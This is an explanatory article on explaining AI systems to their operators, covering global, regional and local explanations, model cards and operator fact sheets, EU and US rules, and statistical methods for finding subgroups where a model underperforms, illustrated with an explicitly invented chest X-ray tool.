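# Global, regional and local explanations for operators of AI systems, and why unstable saliency maps can mislead

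## Who operators are and what an explanation must do for them

An explanation of an AI system is information that helps a person understand what the system does, how well it does it, or why it produced a particular output. The study of such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. It dates from the expert systems of the late 1970s and early 1980s, which imitated specialist reasoning in fields such as medicine and geology. Those programs could print a trace of their steps. According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), developers often found the traces hard to interpret, and specialists did not recognise the reasoning in them. Deep neural networks, which now do much of this work, have no such steps to print.

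Explanations differ in how much they cover. A global explanation describes the whole system: its purpose, limits, data, overall performance and general behaviour. A regional explanation describes how the system behaves or performs on a group of cases that someone can describe in words. A local explanation concerns one output on one case. Which one a person needs depends on their job.

### Operators and their choices

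In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) sorted the people around a machine learning system into six roles. Creators build or own the system, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors use those outputs to make decisions. Decision-subjects are affected by those decisions, data-subjects are the people whose personal data trained the system, and examiners audit or investigate it. At a lender, the employee who deals with the applicant is the operator, while the senior staff who set the rules for acting on the system's output are the executors. One person can also hold several roles. In the paper's medical scenario, the doctor is both operator and executor, though Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the patient, who has the last word on treatment, is the real executor.

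From here on, "operator" means anyone who runs an AI system or acts on its outputs, which merges two of those roles. Radiologists, ambulance dispatchers and content reviewers are all operators in this sense. The definition suits work in which the same person reads the output and decides what to do, but is less suitable when a military analyst reads the output and a commander gives the order, because the analyst then has to choose how much of the explanation to pass on.

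The European Union's AI Act uses "operator" differently. *Article 3*, as the European Commission published it before the 2026 amendments, defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, which covers almost any organisation in the supply chain. A hospital that uses an AI tool is a "deployer". A radiologist there is closest to what the Act describes as a person "to whom human oversight is assigned".

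An operator can accept an AI system's output, check it against other evidence, override it, escalate the case to a colleague, or stop using the system. Most of these choices appear in some form in the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, which covers high-risk systems. It requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. The article does not mention escalation, which comes from ordinary practice in hospitals and control rooms. These duties are not yet binding, and the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the high-risk rules as starting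 on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

An explanation is useful to an operator if it improves these choices. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) counts justified mistrust as a success alongside justified trust, since both help the user decide which work to leave to the machine. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), an earlier review by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues for the US defence research agency DARPA, recommends measuring how well the person and the machine perform together, a test that an explanation can fail even if users like it.

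### An invented example and the words for performance

Suppose a hospital has a tool that flags chest X-rays which may show lung disease, so that a radiologist reads them first. The tool and its figures are invented. The hospital tested the tool on 10,000 images whose correct answers it already knew, and the tool was right on 92% of them. It was right on only 74% of the 800 test images that came from portable machines, which staff wheel to the beds of patients too ill to travel to the X-ray department.

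That is 208 wrong answers on portable images. The error rate was 26% on these images and about 6.4% on all the others. Portable images make up 8% of the test but account for just over a quarter of the mistakes, which an operator can't tell from the overall accuracy of 92%.

The tool is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories (here "flag" and "don't flag"). It gives each image a score, say between 0 and 1, and flags the image if the score reaches a threshold, say 0.5. The margin is the distance between the score and the threshold. An image that scores 0.52 has a margin of 0.02, so a small change in the picture might reverse the answer. An image that scores 0.97 has a margin of 0.47, but a classifier can be wrong even when the margin is wide.

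Accuracy, the share of right answers, doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed cases. If only 8% of the test images showed disease, a tool that never flagged anything would also be right on 92% of them. Testers therefore also report precision, the share of flagged images that really show disease, and sensitivity, the share of images showing disease that the tool flags. If 80 images in a week show disease and the tool flags 100 images, including 60 of those 80, its precision is 60% and its sensitivity is 75%. If the hospital lowers the threshold, the tool flags more images, so sensitivity rises or stays the same and precision usually falls.

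Another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Since AUROC measures only the ranking, a tool can have a high AUROC and still miss many patients if its threshold is too high.

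### Three levels and the questions they answer

At the global level, the operator must decide whether to use the system at all in their setting. This depends on the system's purpose, the data used to build and test it, and its overall results, which developers often set out in a model card, a short standard document about a model. If the maker of the X-ray tool had built and tested it only on adults, a children's ward would know from this information not to use it.

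The regional question is how far the operator can trust the system on cases like this one. For a portable image, 74% is a much better guide than 92%. A slice is a group of cases that share some property and on which testers measure performance separately.

The remaining information concerns the current case. It might be the margin, the quality of the image, or a saliency map, which colours each part of the input by its supposed importance to the model's output.

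Clinicians ask for more than one of these. The intensive care and emergency clinicians in *What Clinicians Want* (2019) wanted to know the context in which a model works and when it may fall short, for instance because it lacked part of a patient's history. They did not expect perfect predictions, and they found a model more trustworthy when its imperfection was frankly admitted. For *Hello AI* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) summarises the result as clinicians wanting both the reasoning on the specific case and the global properties of the model, much as they would from a colleague when discussing a patient.

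Operators may want something different from a local explanation than developers expect. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a team that deliberately gave clinicians predictions of a child's risk of cerebral palsy without any explanation, to see what they would ask. The developers had assumed the clinicians would want technical accounts of the system's inner workings, but the clinicians wanted something they could compare with their own judgement. One of them used the snippets the system flagged to decide, case by case, whether to believe the prediction. Regulators in the workshops behind *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) were mainly concerned that clinicians could use the explanations safely, and showed no strong interest in how a system reached a single decision.

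All of this comes from medicine, much of it from interviews, and a request for information is weak evidence that the information will help. But Mueller, Veinott and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated diagnosis system in which local justifications raised people's immediate satisfaction with a decision, while global explanations affected people's final judgments of how well they understood the system.

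### Where the regional level comes from

Mueller and colleagues credit the distinction between global and local explanations to a 1992 paper by Wick and Thompson. Britton (2019) named the middle level, regional explanations, in *VINE*, which presents a tool for visualising how a model treats different groups of cases. Britton's running example is a model that predicts how many people will use a bike-sharing scheme on a given day. A global explanation might be that warm weather increases ridership. A local one might be that a certain day would have had 10% more riders without the rain. A regional one might be that temperature matters much more at weekends than on weekdays, which neither of the other two would reveal.

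VINE finds such patterns by experiment on the model. Take one day from the data, keep everything about it fixed except the temperature, and run the model at a range of temperatures. The predictions form a curve for that day. Repeat this for all N days and average the curves, and the result is a standard global summary, the partial dependence plot:

average prediction at temperature v = (1/N) × the sum, over all N days, of the model's prediction for that day with its temperature set to v

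Averaging the curves hides any differences between them. VINE instead groups curves of similar shape, then looks for a short rule, such as "weekend", that picks out the days in each group. Britton calls an explanation regional if an algorithm identifies and succinctly describes a region where the model treats many cases alike, if the explanation describes that shared behaviour, or both.

Later researchers mostly use the term "cohort explanation". Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, treat the two terms as equivalent and place VINE in a line of methods that includes REPID and GADGET, which also divide the data into groups automatically. They regard global and local explanations as the two ends of one scale, with all the cases in one group at the global end and each case in its own group at the local end. In their illustration, a model predicts a disease from age and family history,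 and a feature counts as important if a small change in it would alter the prediction. Both features matter for young patients with a strong family history, only age matters for young or middle-aged patients with a weak family history, and neither matters for older patients. An overall ranking that puts age first would not show these differences between groups.

Meng and colleagues add that averaging the local explanations within a group can mislead, because many local methods also use cases outside the group, so the average partly reflects how the model behaves elsewhere. CohEx recomputes each explanation from the group's own members, redraws the groups, and repeats until the grouping stops improving.

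Most of this work concerns how a model behaves in a region, meaning which inputs change its output, but an operator more often needs to know how well the model performs there. The term "regional explanation" covers both, and Britton already included tools that let a user select a subset of the data and compare results such as accuracy.

An explanation in one of the two senses can reveal something that the other misses. Britton retells a well-known case in which a model of pneumonia risk learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma in fact makes pneumonia more dangerous, but doctors treated asthmatic patients so aggressively that they did better than others. A description of the model's behaviour on asthmatics would expose the fault at once, but its accuracy on them might look fine, since the test data would record the same good outcomes. With the X-ray tool, by contrast, the 74% figure is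 enough for a radiologist to know to check portable images more carefully, though it doesn't explain why the tool does badly on them.

### Why the single case comes last

Operators do best to consider purpose first, then slice, then case, because each level affects how far they can rely on the next. If a hospital uses the tool on patients it was not designed or tested for, the test figures do not apply to them, and a map of a single image has no track record either. If the tool is used as intended but the image comes from a portable machine, the radiologist should start from an error rate of about one in four and interpret any local evidence with that rate in mind.

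The nearest precedent for this order comes from interface design. Microsoft's advice on applying the *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, by Amershi, Weld and colleagues, begins with what the system can do, then how well it can do it. The guideline on explaining an output comes much later, among those for when the system is wrong. In *Make clear why the system did what it did*, Microsoft cautions that the mere presence of an explanation has been shown to increase trust and may cause over-reliance. It also warns designers against implying that a local explanation holds for other decisions. Data analysts also tend to start with the whole dataset and drill down, and the software company Fiddler built this approach into the product described in *Introducing Slice and Explain™*.

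The order proposed here, from purpose to slice to case, is a synthesis of these sources, none of which presents the three as one sequence for operators. It should not be rigid, since a strange output on a single image is a good reason to go back and check whether the tool performs poorly on images of that kind.

Preece and colleagues divide explanations differently, into three layers based on what each must show and to whom. The bottom layer, traceability, ties the output to the model's internal states and mainly serves developers and theorists. The middle layer, justification, relates features of the input to the output in meaningful terms. The top layer, assurance, gives users and ethicists reason to be confident that the system does the right thing more generally. For a wildlife monitor that reports a gorilla, traceability is a saliency map, justification is a set of labels on the gorilla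 features that the map highlights, and assurance is a set of examples showing that the system does not mistake humans for gorillas.

All three layers can be local in the sense used here, so they do not correspond to the three levels. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece, Braines and colleagues, 2019) applies them to a single event, a burst of apparently violent movement in a marketplace that turns out to be a ritual dance once the system adds the sound of chanting. Traceability identifies the important parts of the video and audio, justification supports the reading of the scene, and assurance shows that the system considered both harmless and aggressive possibilities.

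Local explanations can also be plausible without being faithful, a risk that an accuracy figure does not carry. A saliency map is faithful if it marks what the model used and nothing else, and plausible if it looks right to a person. If the X-ray tool gives a high score because of a printed label in the corner of the image, but the map highlights a shadow in the lung, the map is plausible but unfaithful. A map that highlighted the label would look absurd but be far more useful, because it would give the radiologist a reason to distrust the output.

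Operators can see whether a map is plausible but not whether it is faithful, so they respond to its plausibility. The clinicians in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* found local explanations especially helpful for their trust when the highlighted features agreed with their clinical knowledge. CREST, a British centre for security research, points out that people are very good at inventing a rationale for any combination of features. Preece, Harborne and colleagues saw a risk of confirmation bias even in convincing highlights, unless the viewer also gets counterfactual cases, which show what would have changed the answer. The main danger is overreliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is wrong. With 208 wrong answers in 800 portable images, a radiologist who skips the check whenever the map looks sensible will have many chances to accept a wrong answer.

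## Documenting what the system is for and where it should not be used

Operators can avoid some wrong answers before a radiologist looks at any saliency map by not running the tool on patients it isn't meant for. They can know which patients those are only if someone has written down what the tool is for.

Misuse often looks like a sensible extension of a good tool. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts, at admission, whether a patient will die during the hospital stay. The team behind it agreed to use it to start conversations about palliative care earlier. At a planning meeting, someone asked whether it could also decide who went to intensive care. The model had done well on past records, at other hospitals and in live use, but those tests measured how well it predicted deaths, not how well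 it identified patients who would benefit from intensive care. Some patients survive because they usually get intensive care, as the asthmatics did in the pneumonia example.

With another tool, INFLUENCE, the mistake went further than a question at a meeting. INFLUENCE estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. Users applied it to the choice of the first treatment, and it gave inadequate recommendations (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*).

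### From model cards to a one-page sheet

The usual form for this information is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a card of one or two pages accompany every released model. The card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the part on out-of-scope uses. One sample entry is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", which a user can check in seconds.

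Mitchell and colleagues wrote for a wide readership that included developers, policymakers and people affected by a model. Sendak and colleagues designed a single-page label for clinicians, called Model Facts, based on the labels of food, drugs and medical devices. Their example label describes a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It includes warnings not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis or, without further evaluation, in intensive care, and not to let the model assign treatment automatically.

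An operator's sheet needs ten items. The first three are the intended use, the intended users and the excluded uses, which together determine whether to use the tool at all. The users matter as much as the use. The X-ray tool is fairly safe when used by radiologists who read every image anyway, because a case it misses only waits longer. If ward doctors looked only at flagged images, nobody would see the disease in the cases it missed. Mitchell and colleagues make the same distinction in their sample card for a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The program is meant to support human moderators, not to moderate by itself.

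Operators who know the required inputs can decide whether to run an image, retake it or do without the tool. If they also know what data the tool was trained and tested on, they can judge whether their patient resembles the patients in that data. Most of the clinicians and AI experts whom Mingels and colleagues interviewed considered this comparison essential. They wanted to know where the data came from, how many patients it covered and which patients the developers had left out.

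Performance figures mean little without the test conditions and the threshold. Sendak and colleagues argue that AUROC does not help a clinician who has just received an alert decide what to do. One clinician in the interviews similarly said that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 may still have the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to state the threshold and explain why they chose it. Sensitivity and precision change with the threshold, and one that works at one hospital may suit another badly.

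The last three items are the version, the known failures and the person to contact about problems. Mitchell and colleagues suggest including an email address for feedback, but a hospital also needs a local contact with the authority to switch the tool off.

A sheet for the X-ray tool might look like this. All the entries are invented.

| Item | Entry | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Moves adult chest X-rays that may show lung disease to the front of the reading queue | Whether to use the tool for this task |
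| Intended users | Radiologists, who read every image, flagged or not | Who may act on a flag |
| Excluded uses | Patients under 18; clearing an image without reading it; choosing a treatment | When to leave the tool off |
| Inputs required | One frontal chest X-ray, uncropped | Whether to run the image, repeat it or go without the tool |
| Training and test data | Training: 150,000 adult images from two other hospitals. Test: 10,000 adult images from this hospital | Whether the figures apply to this patient |
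| Overall performance | Right on 92% of test images; finds 75% of images with disease; 60% of flags are correct | How many misses and false alarms to expect |
| Threshold | Flags at a score of 0.5 or more; the figures above hold only at this setting | How much weight to give a missing flag or a score near 0.5 |
| Version | 2.1; sheet checked on 1 December 2026 | Whether the sheet still applies |
| Known failures | Right on only 74% of images from portable machines | Which outputs to check most carefully |
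| Whom to tell | Duty imaging manager, who can switch the tool off | Where to escalate, and how to stop |

### Technical summaries and what they average away

Data scientists often use "global explanation" differently, to mean a numerical summary of how a model's output depends on its inputs. Three kinds of summary are common.

Feature importance ranks the inputs. In one standard version, the analyst shuffles a single input's values among all the cases, runs the model again, and takes the fall in accuracy as that input's importance.

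Partial dependence, as in the bike-sharing example, traces how the average prediction changes as one input changes.

A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that an analyst trains to copy the outputs of a more complicated model. Its fidelity is the share of cases on which the two agree.

These methods work best on tables of data, where each input has a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. Because a single pixel has no such meaning, an analyst studying the X-ray tool would vary a property of the whole image instead. For example, the hospital could darken and brighten all 10,000 test images and record the tool's average score at each brightness level.

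| Images | Dark | Normal | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the X-ray department (9,200) | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| From portable machines (800) | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| All (10,000) | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.329 |

The bottom row is the partial dependence, and it is flat because a slight rise in the large group cancels a steep fall in the small one. The sum is 0.92 × 0.30 + 0.08 × 0.66 for dark images and 0.92 × 0.34 + 0.08 × 0.20 for bright ones, and the two are equal. On portable images, though, the average score falls from well above the threshold when the image is dark to well below it when the image is bright. An analyst who saw only the bottom row would conclude that brightness doesn't matter.

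Feature importance would not cancel out like this, because it measures lost accuracy regardless of the direction of the change. But it still weights each group by its size. If shuffling the brightness lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on portable images and had no effect on the rest, overall accuracy would fall by only 1.6 points. A surrogate has the same weakness. If its fidelity were 95%, its output would differ from the tool's on 500 of the 10,000 images, and all 500 could be among the 800 portable ones. Partial dependence has a further problem when inputs are related, because setting one to a fixed value can create cases that never occur, such as a newborn who weighs 80 kilograms.

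Such summaries can help developers and a hospital's AI committee find a suspicious pattern like the one with asthma, but they don't help a radiologist with any of the decisions in the sample sheet. Mitchell and colleagues list interpretability methods, including saliency maps, only as possible additions to a card's nine sections.

### What the law requires

In the EU, most of the sheet will become compulsory for high-risk systems. Under the text in force since July 2026, given on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a provider (usually the maker) must supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must cover at least the provider's contact details, the intended purpose, the accuracy users can expect and what could reduce it, human oversight measures, and maintenance. "When appropriate", they must also give the performance on specific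 groups of people and specifications for the input data.

Article 13 does not mention a threshold or a version number. It covers excluded uses only indirectly, through the risks that may arise from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If a system can provide information that helps to explain its outputs, the instructions must describe that capability, but the article does not require an explanation of every output. A provider could therefore comply with the wording of Article 13 and still leave gaps in the sample sheet.

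Article 14, on human oversight, depends on these instructions, because the people who oversee a system can hardly understand its limits if the provider has not stated them. The European Commission's text lets the provider build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital that deploys a system must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first, and immediately. These duties fall on the hospital, so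 a radiologist who notices a problem needs the name in the last row of the sheet.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed all these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Medical devices are still covered, so the August 2028 date applies to tools like the X-ray one. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also matters to operators because providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff are sufficiently AI-literate and need only take measures to support their AI literacy.

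The rules for medical AI may change again before they apply. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a European Commission proposal from December 2025 would make medical device law the main framework for these products. A progress report by the Council of the EU puts the European Parliament's vote on its position in early 2027.

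The United States is about to drop a comparable duty. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified health record software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give its users 31 facts about that tool since January 2025, including who built and paid for it, its intended use and population, its known risks, its training data and how well it performs. ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, issued a final rule on 28 October 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that ends the requirement on 28 December 2026. The rule's stated aim is to reduce the burden on developers.

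The office justified the removal partly by claiming that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. The law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility at the proposal stage. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some objected that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that choose, buy and monitor software. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their contracts and to require them again with every model update.

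The X-ray tool would fall under a different part of US law, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses medical images as a medical device. In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator jointly issued non-binding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, makers should consider who needs information, what they need, and when and where to provide it. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute advised organisations in *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020) to train the staff who act on a system's outputs, including on its limitations. This guidance is not a statutory code, and the Office placed it under review after a new data law passed in June 2025.

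### What makers write and what operators read

Audits of published model cards show that developers document a model's engineering far better than its limits. Most of these audits cover Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards there and found the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements in over 90% of them. About 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses. Many mentioned limitations, but few discussed them in depth.

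A much larger automated count had worse results. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covered about 98,000 models and found technical limitations documented for 17% of them, training datasets for 39% and a safety risk assessment for 10%. It found no intended use documented for any model, which is very unlikely to be right because other audits have found model cards with sections on use. The extraction software probably missed that text, and it may have missed some of the limitations too.

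Even a completed section may not help. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, reports disclaimers such as "not intended for production" in 11.6% of the completed limitations sections. Among the 100 most prominent cards, the share was about 89%. Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but it gives an operator no way to tell suitable uses from unsuitable ones. The paper also cites a Hugging Face user study in which people said the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write.

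Models on a sharing site are mostly free, and their developers have no duty to document them, so these percentages do not carry over to commercial hospital software. Evidence on that software is more limited, but *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European interview study, reports that model cards are not yet widely used and that relevant information from manufacturers is lacking.

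It is uncertain whether operators would read a better sheet. Mingels and colleagues showed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands three documents about the same model: a model card, a Model Facts label and TRIPOD-AI, a reporting checklist for academic papers. Participants liked the first page of Model Facts most and the model card least, though they wanted the label to include the size of the training data. Many clinicians said they or their colleagues wouldn't have time to read up on a model, and some expected users to skip or forget disclaimers. They wanted a summary inside the software, with more detail on demand.

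These preferences call for some caution because everyone saw the documents in the same order, and each document had its own layout, which may have mattered as much as the content. The interviews also can't show whether a sheet changes what clinicians do. Sendak and colleagues offered their label as a starting point that still needed rigorous testing, and noted that researchers have tested the similar "Drug Facts" boxes for medicines in several randomised trials.

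In the interviews, AI experts said that developers without much clinical background struggle to judge which misuses are dangerous, which helps explain why exclusions are so often missing or vague. They recommended writing the warnings with clinicians and watching for misuse in practice sessions. Some experts wanted the software to block cases outside its scope, but clinicians were divided. One objected that a fixed age limit would override a doctor's judgement, because some 60-year-olds function like people over 70. Blocking therefore suits exclusions that require little judgement, such as the wrong type of scan.

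A complete sheet can also go out of date. The sample card for the toxicity program gives results for versions 1 and 5 side by side. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the developers had largely corrected this by version 5. An update can also introduce a fault that the old sheet does not mention. Displaying the version number on the tool's screen would let an operator notice when the sheet describes a different version. Sendak and colleagues also want a new label whenever a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere, and a committee to approve it, much as hospital committees oversee medicines.

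Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's accuracy depends on its maker's honesty, and they also recommend outside audits. A hospital can do some of this checking itself by recording how often its staff overrule the tool. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human clinical review, so reviewers reversed more than half of the cases it had not approved. An overall rate like this would not show which kinds of request the AI got wrong. The entry for known failures has the same limit, because a maker can list only the groups of cases that someone has measured separately, as the hospital did with its portable images.

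## Finding and measuring the groups of cases where the system does worse

The hospital could measure the X-ray tool on portable images because it recorded which machine took each picture. Many groups where a system does worse have no such record. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A single label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually and clinically different kinds of case, and nobody has marked which is which. The average result then mostly reflects the most common kinds.

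Their clearest example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewing a chest X-ray model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether it had a drain. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure was fairly high despite the weaker result for the rest. Missing the cases without drains is dangerous because those patients have not been treated yet, and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

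Reading through errors this way can reveal a group nobody anticipated, but it depends on what one person notices, and rare groups are easy to miss. A specialist can also list the important subtypes beforehand and label the test images to match. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip fracture model, sensitivity was 98.1% overall and 90.0% on subtle fractures. A less laborious option is to have software group similar images, then compare the groups' error rates. With the pneumothorax cases, 84% of the images in the low-error group had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error group. On a set of bone X-rays, the same software did not find a useful way to separate the images.

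### Measuring recorded groups

Recorded properties are the best place to start, because they are easy to check and operators can usually recognise them. A hospital would compare the system's performance across sites, machines, patient groups and time periods. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises separate tests by medical characteristics, demographics and scanning equipment, and notes that performance on subsets is important for FDA approval. Checking only one or two properties is risky. In one test of eye disease models, reported in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, the share of missed retinopathy cases differed by 3 percentage points between the sexes and by 43 points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 60–80.

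An accuracy figure for a group needs a margin of error. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true accuracy in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests:

accuracy ± 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of cases)

For the X-ray tool, this gives:

| Images | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 592 of 800 | 74% | 71–77% |
| All others | 8,608 of 9,200 | 93.6% | 93.1–94.1% |

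If the hospital had only 40 portable images and the tool were equally accurate on them, the interval would be about 14 points either way, or 60–88%. Ten or eleven errors in 40 would still be far more than the two or three expected at the usual rate. So the hospital could tell from 40 images that the tool does worse on portable images, but not whether it gets one in eight wrong or two in five.

The formula must count only the cases that the measure uses. If 80 of the 800 portable images showed disease, a sensitivity of 75% would be calculated from those 80 alone, and its interval would be nearly 10 points either way. The formula also assumes that cases are independent. Ten images of one patient give the hospital less information than one image from each of ten patients.

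When groups are very small, a gap between them may be due to chance. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) illustrates slicing with a table of 16 loan applicants. The model is right on all seven women and on six of the nine men. This could suggest that it does worse on men, but three errors assigned to applicants at random would all fall on men about 15% of the time.

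### Allowing for the number of groups tried

A tester who checks many groups will find some that look bad by luck. Suppose the hospital tests 200 groups on which the tool does no worse than elsewhere, and raises an alarm whenever a result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. It should expect about ten false alarms. Even with eight independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%.

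The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 200 slices is tested at 0.025%. This keeps false alarms rare but makes it easy to overlook real problems in small groups. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices the tester reports. The portable slice would be significant under either method, because its gap of 19.6 points is more than twelve times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference.

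Slices that pass still need to be measured on fresh data. A search picks out groups partly because the model happened to make more errors on those particular images, so their measured accuracy tends to be too low. The tester can search one half of the data and measure on the other half, or collect new cases that fit the description. To measure an accuracy of about 74% to within 5 points, the hospital would need roughly 300 new portable images with checked answers.

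### Searching a table of records

Records with many columns allow far too many combinations to check by hand. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a program called Slice Finder that searches them automatically. It needs a table with one row per case, containing the recorded properties, the right answer and the model's output. The main version of the search works like this:

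1. Turn numbers such as age into bands, so that every slice is a short rule such as "machine = portable".
2. Give each case a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer.
3. For every slice with one condition, compare the average loss inside it with the average loss outside it, and compute the effect size: √2 × (loss inside − loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside). This expresses the gap in standard deviations.
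4. Take the slices whose effect size reaches a chosen threshold, largest slice first, and test whether the gap could be chance. The program uses Welch's t-test, which allows for groups of unequal size and spread.
5. Report the slices that pass. Add one more condition to the slices that failed either check, and repeat from step 3 until there are as many slices as the user requested.

Slice Finder limits false alarms with a method called alpha-investing, which starts with a small allowance of error probability. Tests use up this allowance, and each slice found to be statistically significant adds some back. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this method works when the number of tests isn't known in advance. Testing large slices first also helps, because they are more likely to be real problems.

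If the loss for the X-ray tool is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the effect size for "machine = portable" is √2 × (0.26 − 0.064) / √(0.192 + 0.060), or about 0.55. This is a medium effect by the usual rule of thumb, and it exceeds the threshold of 0.4 that Chung and colleagues used in several of their experiments. The program would report the slice in the first round. But it does not subdivide a slice it has already reported, so the hospital would have to check separately whether most of the portable errors came from one ward.

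Chung and colleagues tried the program on US census records, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The top slice was married people, 14,065 of about 30,000, with an effect size of 0.58. The list also included the 94 people with a capital gain of exactly $3,103. An alternative version based on a decision tree returned a slice of seven people defined by four conditions, which is too small and specific to act on. *AutoSlicer* (2022) sets a minimum slice size to avoid such results. Godfrey and colleagues explain that a minimum also speeds up the search, because adding conditions can only make a slice smaller.

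### Searching images for what nobody recorded

Slice Finder can find only combinations of columns that exist. For images, the best-known alternative is Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built in three steps:

1. **Embed.** A model trained on pictures and their captions turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Images with similar content get similar numbers, and so do words that describe them.
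2. **Slice.** A statistical procedure, a mixture model, sorts the cases into groups that are alike in their embeddings, their right answers and the predictions of the model under test. A weight sets how much the answers and predictions count. Too low a weight gives tidy groups with ordinary error rates, and too high a weight gives groups full of errors that have little else in common.
3. **Describe.** The program looks for words whose numbers lie close to those of the group.

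Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew which slice was weak. Domino found the slice in 36% of the settings and produced its exact name in 35%, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. A search that finds no weak slice is therefore poor evidence that the model has none.

In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino to use radiology reports and image records as well as the images. To describe a group, their program picks words that appear more often for the group's errors than for correctly classified cases of the same class. They trained chest X-ray classifiers to be faulty and measured how many of the ten most typical images in a discovered group had the property behind the fault. The figures below are averages over repeated runs.

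| Information searched | Misleading link with medical devices | Too few side views in training | Wrong labels on frontal views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Images and records | 64% | 76% | 69% |
| Records only | 54% | 91% | 36% |
| All errors, without a search | 47% | 30% | 67% |

Searching the records worked best for side views because the records state the view. For wrong labels, searching the images alone was no better than taking all the errors together. The scores are also somewhat higher than a hospital should expect, because Liu and colleagues reported the best of up to five groups in each run, and a hospital that did not know the fault would not know which group was best.

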